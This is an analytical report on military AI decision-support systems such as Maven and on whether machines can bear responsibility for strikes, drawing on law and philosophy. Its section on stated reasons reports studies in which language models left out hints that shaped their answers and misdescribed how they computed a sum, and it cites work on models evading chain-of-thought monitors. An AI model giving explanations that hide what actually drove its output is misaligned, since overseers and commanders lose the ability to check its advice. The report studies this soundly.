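# Accountability and risk-awareness requirements for military decision-support systems

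## What decision-support systems do in military command

A military decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts what may happen or recommends action, but a human formally makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance, war games and choosing what to attack. Most of the controversy concerns their use in attacks, where a mistake can kill people the law protects.

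Military decision-support systems predate the current wave of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first ones to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a simple example of the older kind, a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same numbers produce the same answer every time, and anyone can check it by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and even specialists often struggle to trace how a given input led to a given output.

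The best-documented of the newer systems is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

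### Describing, predicting, recommending

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives decision-support systems three functions: description, prediction and recommendation. Descriptive systems filter information and flag what may matter. Maven's computer-vision models, for instance, search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each potential target on the user's screen. Predictive systems forecast events, such as where enemy troops will move next. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) adds a logistics example, a report of which friendly units are most likely to run short of ammunition. Systems that recommend nominate targets or propose a course of action. Maven can propose and rank the forces that might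 carry out a given strike, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

A product may perform one or all of these functions, and the functions overlap. A yellow box around a truck is a description, but it also works as advice about where to look, and a truck without a box will probably get less attention. Wood and colleagues point out that a system that only processes intelligence can make exactly the same error as one that nominates targets. Recommendation still deserves separate treatment because its output carries more weight. People who receive a nomination can hand over part of the task of deciding who might die, which they mostly cannot do with a summary of intercepted radio traffic.

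Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases the software seems to weaken it. This report uses the term because it is standard, not to imply that any particular system helps.

### The chain of command and the targeting cycle

Military authority runs down a chain of command, from political leaders through senior commanders to the unit that fires. Each commander gives orders to those below and answers to those above. A senior commander also has a staff of officers who gather information and prepare decisions for the commander to make.

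Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) draws on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist to describe how a staff turns a request into an attack. A commander asks for options, and the intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what consequences various strikes would have. Planners convert the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for air units. Decision-support software takes over parts of this work. Like the staff, it influences the commander but issues no orders in its own name.

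Military doctrines divide the work into phases, and they do so in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into a targeting cycle of four:

1. Commanders set the goals of the effort.
2. Staffs identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Units carry out the mission, finding the target and attacking it.
4. Analysts assess what the attack achieved.

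In practice the phases overlap and repeat, and software plays a larger role in some than in others. In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought its use in the first phase was more an aspiration than a fact, though computer war games may shape goals indirectly. Software matters most in the second phase. A system can flag a person as a possible target because that person's movements and contacts resemble those of people already under suspicion, as systems that Israel used in Gaza reportedly did. It can also suggest munitions or map the infrastructure around a site, which may improve estimates of civilian harm. In the third phase software tracks a target's location and shows which weapons are available. In the fourth it helps assess the damage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

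Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, working with Maven in 2022, did targeting work that had occupied 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, so the ratio is rough. Even so, the program must now do much of the reading, sorting and discarding that officers once did.

Other parts of the process have changed less. American doctrine still sets a 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes. About 24 of those hours go to developing a prioritized target list, 30 to matching targets with weapons and aircraft, and six to writing the order, with some overlap between stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the target-list work is still done in spreadsheets and slides, and they consider this work one of the best opportunities for new software.

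### How autonomous weapons differ, and where the line blurs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not use AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons in the third phase only, while decision-support systems can appear in all four.

People who use an autonomous weapon decide in general terms beforehand, for example by fixing the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon then applies that decision to whatever it meets, whereas people who use a decision-support system make each particular decision themselves after seeing the software's output. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian car as a military vehicle, it attacks the car unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, an attack follows only if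 someone believes the output and acts on it. This extra step is the main safety argument for decision support, but its value depends on what the person does with the output.

An operator who would approve any recommendation has no effect on the outcome. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations effectively turns the system into an autonomous weapon. Sun Chenghao, who takes part in a US-China dialogue on AI and security, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that in many systems that nominally keep a human in control, the human role is often "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight".

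Maven can exchange data directly with the system that the US Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery. Once a human approves, Maven automatically passes the target information and fire orders to the guns, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a familiar source of error but also a step at which another person would have read them. Some experimental programmes go further, with software that cues a weapon to a target on the user's behalf.

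The same system can be a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system must be classified by how it is used, that is, how its operators have configured it, what it connects to, and who must authorize what. The classification matters because the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

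### One strike request, from intelligence to estimate

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a strike request might pass through a decision-support system. Their example is hypothetical, but public demonstrations of Maven show several of the same steps, so it is a fair guide to current practice.

Analysts begin by asking the system to find and prioritize targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which local people mention unusual military movement. The view first narrows here, because the system omits anything no sensor recorded. It also carries over any errors in its databases, such as the outdated American maps of a school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile struck in February 2026. No one can check all the raw material. In 2022 an executive of the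 satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

The system then presents a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilian infrastructure for each entry. Ranking narrows the view again, because a busy officer reads from the top and the order depends on a criterion that somebody chose earlier. Klare reports that Maven's users can sort targets into types, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by strategic importance. The ranking does not show how close the decision was between the fifth entry and the fifteenth. Presentation also affects judgment. Wood and colleagues cite research on framing, the tendency of people to judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented.

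A targeting analyst picks a high-priority target and asks for strike options. The system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions, optimizing for low risk to civilians and friendly forces. It offers only ways to strike, a limit that is easy to miss. If it would be better to keep watching for an hour or to leave the target alone, one of the people involved has to think of it.

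Then new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move. The analyst asks for fresh options that use only forces already in the area. This time a human has narrowed the options, for a sensible reason, and the software applies that limit. The revised option involves a munition with a larger blast radius, and the system updates its estimate of civilian harm accordingly. Before the target leaves, the officer, the authorizing commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that it escapes against the added danger to civilians. With Maven, a human officer reviews the recommendations and either authorizes the strike or sends the package up for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

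Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that decision-support systems structure the decision before the human enters it. That seems right, but it was also true of human staffs. No commander in 2003 saw the raw intelligence, because 2,000 people stood between the commander and the data and discarded most of it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before these tools analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On his account, the software gives people time to think. The design of the software does not determine whether they use that time for thinking or for more targets.

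### Three rules that govern an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to each of these steps. Blanchard and Bruun trace its three most relevant rules to Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and to customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to protect them, including verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack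 if it turns out to be unlawful.

In the example above, distinction bears on the ranked list, specifically on whether the concealed vehicles are really military. Precautions bear on the switch to the larger munition and on whether the officers could wait for a better weapon. Proportionality bears on the final estimate, but an estimate of civilian casualties supplies only one side of the comparison. Somebody still has to judge the military advantage of destroying the vehicles, and then whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to it. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

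In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the legal duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself. The committee objects to attacks launched solely on the basis of the software's output, but not to the tools as such. It notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and that commanders treat these estimates as one source of information among several. It also thinks careful use of AI could reduce harm to civilians.

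### The proposed restriction

The proposal would exclude decision-support systems from military command, or limit their role in it, if they cannot bear responsibility or cannot assess risk. A system in a limited role might forecast ammunition shortages but not nominate targets.

The closest thing to an official statement of the idea comes from China. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, studied the People's Liberation Army Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese military leadership. A 2025 article there argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, and 153 in 2025. The counts come from keyword searches and reflect what the military is willing to print, which may differ from what its officers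 believe or do. The newspaper takes the milder version of the restriction, accepting software that processes information and drafts options as long as a commander decides.

The newspaper refers to bearing risk, which means having something to lose. The proposal concerns a different ability, assessing risk, which means working out what may go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A weather model can assess the risk of a storm although it has nothing at stake, and a frightened conscript who bears a great deal of risk may assess it poorly.

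The responsibility condition requires that anything shaping a decision to use force be able to bear responsibility for it. The risk condition requires that anything shaping such a decision be able to assess what may go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A system that fails either condition falls under the restriction. Both conditions apply to everything that shapes the decision, including the program that drew the yellow box, and not only to whoever makes it.

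## What responsibility means, and whether a machine could bear it

*Hart on Responsibility* retells a story about a drunken sea captain, which the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because protecting them was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was sane. A court held him responsible for his negligence. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, the captain would still have caused the loss of the ship if the doctors had found him insane.

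Hart's list has four entries, according to Boxer (2014), in *Hart’s Senses of ‘Responsibility’*: role, cause, liability and capacity. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six, and the Edinburgh Declaration, a statement on responsible AI that Devitt (2022) cites, has five. Not much depends on the number. For military software it helps to separate five senses, and an officer who nominates a target can illustrate all of them:

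- Causing an outcome: the nomination made a difference to what happened.
- Holding a role with duties: the officer must verify a target before passing it on, and neglects that duty even if no harm follows.
- Being answerable: others may demand the officer's reasons, and the officer can give the ones that led to the nomination.
- Deserving blame: the officer did wrong and has no adequate excuse.
- Being liable to sanction: someone with the authority to do so may demote, fine or imprison the officer.

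Liability does not require blame, since a defence ministry may pay compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault. An officer who dies in an attack may deserve blame that no court can act on. The Edinburgh Declaration adds that responsibility is always owed to someone. An officer may owe reasons to a superior, to a court and to the families of the dead, and an explanation that satisfies the superior may not satisfy the families.

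### The conditions for blame

Most accounts of blame require that a person controlled the act and knew what it might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists both conditions, along with freedom from coercion. Many philosophers add the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces through Hart to Aristotle the core idea that people are answerable only if they can grasp the considerations that bear on their action and direct their own behaviour.

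The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises the most influential modern account of control, from a 1998 book by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They ask whether the process that led to an act responds to reasons. A hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it, and so lacks control. The process may miss some good reasons, but its responses must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons it picks up must be moral. For example, an officer who would call off an attack to spare ten civilians should also call it off to spare a hundred. Since the test concerns what would happen if the reasons were different, an investigator can try at least part of it on a machine.

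Of the conditions for responsibility, knowledge is the one most often missing in ordinary mistakes. Someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that nobody had reason to expect is probably not to blame. Devitt applies this idea to military teams, whose members are not to blame for acting on bad information unless they kept themselves uninformed. They can still be reckless if they foresaw the harm and did nothing, or negligent if they never considered a probable harm.

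The standard example for sensitivity to moral reasons is Susan Wolf's JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator who grows up to be the same kind of ruler. JoJo acts as he wants to and is content with the person he is. Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to blame him, because his upbringing left him unable to see that torture is wrong. Philosophers known as attributionists reply that his cruelty expresses his own judgments, and that this is enough to make him blameworthy.

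The dispute matters for machines because one common objection to machine responsibility is that engineers gave the machine its values, much as a dictator gave JoJo his. If JoJo's history matters to Wolf only because it damaged his moral understanding, then a model's training would not by itself exempt the model from responsibility. Whether the model was responsible would depend on what it can now understand. Fischer and Ravizza are stricter, because they require that the process behind an action belong to the agent in a way that depends on the agent's history. A trained model might well fail that requirement.

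Philosophers also separate excuses from exemptions. An officer who acts on a wrong map has an excuse for that act, but others can still demand better of the officer in general. A small child is exempt because it does not yet make sense to demand better of them. Whether a machine has an excuse matters only if it is not exempt.

Control, knowledge and moral sensitivity are capacities, or depend on capacities and the circumstances of the act. Role and liability depend on social standing, meaning whether other people recognise something as an officer, a party to a contract or a defendant. Answerability depends on both, because it requires the capacity to give reasons and a relationship in which somebody is entitled to ask for them.

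Some philosophers think standing matters for blame as well. On one reading of P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", being responsible is nothing more than being a proper target of resentment and gratitude within a community's practices. Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI ethics, defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions" and sees no good reason for societies to deem machines responsible. But if responsibility depends entirely on a society's practices, a society could make a radar set blameworthy by decree. R. Jay Wallace avoids this problem by arguing that the practice of blame has its own standard of fairness, which rules out blaming those who cannot grasp moral reasons. That seems the better view, because a society can assign duties and debts to almost anything but cannot make it understand them.

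### Sparrow's argument from punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's software has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks whom to charge in this case, and rules out the machine in six steps:

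1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. To hold something morally responsible is to treat it as a fitting object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
3. So nothing can be morally responsible unless people can at least conceive of punishing it.
4. Treatment counts as punishment only if it makes its object suffer.
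5. The suffering must matter morally. If the machine turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had wronged it and owed it recompense.
6. No machine in existence or on the drawing board can suffer in this way.

Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also rules out holding the designers or the commander responsible once a weapon is autonomous enough. That would leave a responsibility gap, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

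The paper considers whether a court could punish a robot by docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. None of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered. A robot that did suffer would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk.

Sparrow's argument is about weapons, but he extends the worry to systems that give advice. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He leaves open whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong and the pilot fires. He accepts that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term.

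*Punishing Robots* replies that punishment does not need suffering. People usually punish to deter, rehabilitate, incapacitate or exact retribution. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it. Deterrence works on humans through unpleasant feelings, but the essay argues that the threat of failure could deter a machine. Suppose a commander orders a robot to clear a house and tells it that, if it kills anyone unarmed, there is a 90% chance that a reviewer will declare the mission a failure. A robot designed to maximise mission success would then kill an unarmed person only if sparing that person would push its chance of success below 10%. That leaves retribution, which the essay considers too small a good to outweigh the soldiers' lives that such robots might save.

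This is a plausible account of how to control a machine but a weak account of how one could be responsible. The commander wrote the penalty into the order, so the robot's restraint depends on how well the order is written. One of the essay's footnotes shows the problem. A robot with permission to kill up to three unarmed people reaches the last of four rooms without having killed any, and three civilians are inside. Nothing in its orders now discourages it from throwing in a grenade, whereas a soldier who understood why the limit existed would still hold back. The essay uses this to argue for continued human supervision, which is fair, but supervision returns the moral judgment to the supervisor.

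The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that human guilt is partly a mechanism for correcting errors. Blame from others prompts guilt, which leads people to revise how they see the kind of situation in which they chose badly. The article argues that robots will need something that works the same way if they are to be useful in society. Sparrow would presumably put this "guilt" in inverted commas, as he does with the "suffering" of a robot with unoiled gears. A functional equivalent may be enough if the purpose of guilt is to prevent the next wrong, but it will not satisfy relatives of the dead who want someone to be sorry.

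Another reply gives up the link between responsibility and deserved punishment. In 1930 Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible means looking for "the correct point of application of the motive", the place where reward or punishment will improve future conduct. Developers train language models with rewards, so a model in training would easily qualify, but so would a dog. Critics also point out that, if improving conduct is all that counts, it can be right to treat an innocent person as guilty.

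Conversational theories are more promising. They treat blame as a message that calls for a reply, such as a justification or an apology. Gary Watson argues that sending the message makes sense only if the other party can understand it. On this view, a machine would need moral understanding, and suffering would matter only if a sincere apology required it. Gideon Rosen, however, thinks that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. On his view, Sparrow's condition that a responsible agent must be able to suffer applies again.

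Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers shows that the capacity to suffer is not enough for responsibility. Children suffer when adults punish them, and people feel for them, but Sparrow exempts them because they do not understand the full moral significance of what they do and so cannot connect the punishment with the crime. He therefore needs two conditions, suffering and understanding, yet his argument against machines relies almost entirely on suffering. If machines came to understand moral reasons without feeling anything, the argument would still show that nobody could take retribution on them, but not that nobody could demand reasons from them.

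### Accountability without moral responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid the question of suffering by first asking where a good or bad act came from, and only then whether its source deserves blame. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child has done something good, and trainers reward and correct such dogs although nobody thinks they are morally responsible.

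People can deal with a harmful program in a similar way, by modifying, isolating or deleting it. Humans set the threshold for judging its conduct. For a targeting program, this could be a maximum rate of labelling civilian vehicles as military, and a program that exceeded it would be bad in this technical sense. Floridi and Sanders also see a practical benefit. Investigators who can name a program as the source of a harm will feel less pressure to find a human culprit in every case.

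Floridi and Sanders call such agents "accountable", but the word can mislead. Accountability usually means that someone must explain a decision to others who can impose consequences, and a dog cannot explain its decisions. Floridi and Sanders mean that the agent is causally responsible for an outcome and can be corrected, which is already true of much existing software.

Their definition also depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. A program may look autonomous and adaptive to its user, while its designer sees fixed rules. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this dependence to argue against the definition. If a table that never changes controls the program, then from the designer's position the program is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A language model whose internal settings stay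 fixed after training is a borderline case, because it still adapts to what its user writes, sometimes strikingly. An inquiry into a bad strike has good reason to take the designer's view, because that view shows what someone could have changed.

Deborah Johnson objects on different grounds. She argues that computers work only because people design, install and instruct them, and that treating the program as a separate moral agent draws attention away from those people. This does not refute the classification, because an investigator can name the program as the source of an error and then ask who deployed it. But it is a persuasive warning about what institutions tend to do, since an army that has just bombed the wrong building has an obvious motive to end the investigation once the program has been blamed.

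### Companies and legal persons

Companies are the usual precedent for holding something nonhuman responsible. A company can own property, sign contracts, owe duties and pay damages, though it feels no guilt. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) asks why, if people hold companies morally responsible, they should not hold intelligent machines morally responsible too.

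Philosophers disagree about whether companies are moral agents. Devitt reports the argument that an organisation cannot be one because, unlike its members, it cannot feel guilt or shame. But people do blame companies, often for outcomes that no single employee chose. The political scientist Neta Crawford wants to treat armed forces the same way. In her view, much of the civilian harm in war comes from rules of engagement, standard procedures and training, so blaming a few "bad apples" misses the cause. Devitt adopts this view as a premise without claiming to have settled the debate.

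Even if companies are responsible, the analogy gives less support to machine responsibility than it seems to. A company has no feelings. It can answer for its actions only because of the people in it, and most of its sensitivity to sanctions comes from them too. A fine reduces what its owners have, and its managers may lose their jobs after a scandal. When a court demands an explanation, employees search the files and an executive testifies. The company can also change its procedures because people inside it understand what went wrong. A machine has no such people inside it. Its developer and operator do have such people, but can already answer in their own names.

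Lawmakers could still make a machine a legal person. Legal personality is a legal status that has never required a mind. Maritime courts, for example, let creditors bring claims against a ship. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea. Utah passed a law in 2024 barring its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

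An electronic person could pay victims only if somebody had given it money, so in practice it would resemble an insurance fund. That might be useful where fault is hard to prove. But a contractor could also use it to shield itself from claims, by putting a little money into the machine's account and then arguing that victims should sue the machine. In the military case, states already owe reparation for unlawful acts by their armed forces, so putting a separate legal person between the victim and the state would add very little to what the victim can claim.

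### Four cases

The table applies the five senses of responsibility to a radar set, a child soldier, a company and a current language model that gives reasons and accepts correction.

| Sense | Radar set | Child soldier | Company | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its staff | Yes |
| Holds a role with duties | No, only a function | Adults impose one, wrongly | Yes, by law and contract | Performs tasks, but owes no duties in law |
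| Is answerable | No | In part | Yes, through its officers | In part |
| Deserves blame | No | Little or none | Disputed | No convincing case yet |
| Is liable to sanction | No | Can suffer, but punishment is unfair | Yes, from its own assets | No; sanctions fall on people and organisations |

A radar set is clearly not responsible for the harm it causes. If its false echo leads to a death, technicians will repair or scrap it, but nobody would ask it why. A child soldier can say why he fired, and his answer may be true ("the commander told me to"). But he does not have enough moral understanding, or enough freedom from the adults around him, for his answer to count as an adult's would.

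Unlike the radar set, the language model can give a relevant reply when an officer asks why it ranked one vehicle above another. If the officer adds that the building next door is now a hospital, the recommendation will often change in the right direction. This is some evidence of the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require, but it is not conclusive, since a model may respond well to considerations someone mentions and overlook the same considerations when they are buried in the data.

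Some older objections to machine responsibility are stronger than others against such a system. Bernd Stahl argued in 2006 that computers cannot reason morally because they do not understand the information they process, and that such understanding would require taking part in moral discourse. Current models do take part in it, at least outwardly, so the objection now has to rest on the claim that they do so without understanding. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they act like moral agents but lack sentience, the capacity to feel, and so lack the understanding that responsibility needs. No improvement in a model's answers could refute her objection, and there is no agreed test for sentience in machines.

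Accepting correction also means less for a model than for a person. An officer who learns from a mistake takes the lesson to the next posting. A model may acknowledge an error and give a better answer, but the correction does not carry over to the next conversation unless someone retrains the model or stores a note for it. Ready agreement can also be a fault, because a model that accepts every objection will accept a mistaken one from a tired major.

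### Whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

Answerability requires giving the reasons on which one acted, not a plausible justification that had nothing to do with the decision. Experiments published in 2025 cast doubt on whether language models can do this reliably.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the reasoning that a model writes out before answering mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They then picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. The reasoning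 that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a second Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

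The evidence is mixed. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to use what it writes. A model can use a hint to a multiple-choice question without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint unmentioned. Long intelligence assessments may be closer to the hard tasks. But written reasoning becomes less revealing as models become able to do more without it. The models in all these experiments are also old by now, so the exact percentages should not be applied to the systems armed forces use today.

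People cannot reliably report their own reasoning either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. A commander who explains a strike may also, in good faith, give reasons that did not drive the decision.

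If human explanations are also unreliable, it seems unfair to disqualify a machine for the same weakness, but there are two relevant differences. An officer who gives reasons to an inquiry is committed to them. Investigators can compare them with what the officer said and did at the time, and an officer who lied may lose a career, while a model has nothing comparable at stake. The machine has the advantage that investigators can run the same model again with a single fact changed, hundreds of times if necessary, and measure whether that fact affected the recommendation, which they can't do with a commander. This test requires the exact version of the model and a record of its input, and it shows which facts mattered but not necessarily why.

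In daily work, an officer may not need to know the model's actual reasons. If the model justifies nominating a target by citing a launcher in a satellite image, the officer can check whether the launcher is there. The justification can be sound even if something else produced the ranking, such as a faulty database entry or a tendency to rank certain neighbourhoods higher. But checking the image will not reveal that other cause, which will also affect the ranking of the next target.

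### What a machine could bear

Machines can already be responsible in the causal sense, and people can already correct them. Floridi and Sanders require no more than this, but their standard is too weak for a rule about military command because any equipment that can fail would meet it.

Answerability is the sense of responsibility that a machine might come to meet. Current language models give reasons when asked, but those reasons do not dependably reflect the process that produced the output. Researchers can work on this problem and measure their progress without deciding whether machines have feelings. Even a model whose reasons dependably reflected that process would need someone with the right to question it and the power to act on its answers.

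Roles and liability depend on institutions. A legislature could assign duties to a machine and require a fund from which victims could claim compensation. It could do this as easily for a bad machine as for a good one, so this legal standing would not be evidence that the machine's advice deserved trust.

Blame is the form of responsibility that a machine is least likely to bear. If blame requires suffering, as Sparrow holds, nobody has shown that any machine qualifies, and building one that did would create another being that could be made to suffer. If it requires only moral understanding, a future system might qualify, though developers train models to produce the same behaviour that would count as evidence of that understanding.

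The effect of the responsibility condition therefore depends heavily on which sense of responsibility its supporters mean. If they mean blame, the condition excludes language models, but it also excludes radar sets and paper maps, and armies have never applied such a condition to maps. Supporters would have to explain why a recommendation is different. If they mean answerability, they have a reason to treat language models and maps differently. Nobody reads a map's markings as an explanation of why the map should be trusted, but a language model explains its advice, and an officer may act on that advice because of an explanation that had little to do with how the model produced it.

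## Whether machine advice leaves nobody responsible

If a program cannot be blamed for a bad strike, then either people are to blame or nobody is. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, who set it out in 2004 with mostly civilian examples (Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*). In one, the lifts in an office tower learn its traffic patterns and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer did not write the rule that stranded him, because the lifts had adjusted their own settings while in use, and nobody in the building wrote it either. The reasoning runs as follows:

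1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine acts on patterns drawn from data or experience, which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or inspect.
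4. So some harms come from behaviour that neither of them controlled well enough.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
6. So it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those harms.

Matthias does not state the fifth step, but Danaher (2022) includes it in his version in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Matthias thought that law and morality would have to adapt because giving up learning machines was unrealistic. But Sparrow would rather give up autonomous weapons than hold officers responsible for things they could not control.

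Advice needs a different version of the argument, because a person stands between the output and the attack:

1. Commanders are responsible for an attack only to the extent that they knew the relevant facts and could reasonably have decided otherwise.
2. Commanders who act on a recommendation get some of those facts from the system.
3. Sometimes they cannot check the facts, or the reasoning behind the recommendation, before they have to act.
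4. The people who built, tested and approved the system could not foresee this particular recommendation.
5. The system cannot bear responsibility.
6. So when such a recommendation is wrong, nobody is responsible for the result.

Most of the weight now rests on the third step, which is true in some headquarters and false in others.

### The commander decided

The obvious reply is that a human made the decision and is responsible for it. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check, and nobody thinks that a scout's wrong report leaves a gap in responsibility. According to Danaher, the philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly argues that people can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, even if they don't control the immediate cause, and that the same holds for any machine they supervise.

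Commanders also know that the program can be wrong, so those who order an attack based on unchecked advice may be reckless even if they did not know about the particular error.

Matthias considers a version of this reply in his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He asks whether a human expert could confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea because the program was meant for places that have no expert. A military headquarters does have experts, so the reply is much stronger there. But Matthias adds that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis, and this is partly true of targeting too, because armies buy these systems to get through more material than their people can read.

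Human approval alone also does little to establish responsibility. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines a future version of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. She authorises every shot but has no time to judge any of them, and letting go could mean losing the ship. Simpson doubts that she is responsible in the way that would justify holding her individually liable for a mistake. The case is extreme, since staffs usually plan air strikes over hours or days, but it shows that holding a commander responsible for acting on machine advice assumes the commander had a fair chance of telling good advice from bad.

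### Reasoning that nobody can inspect

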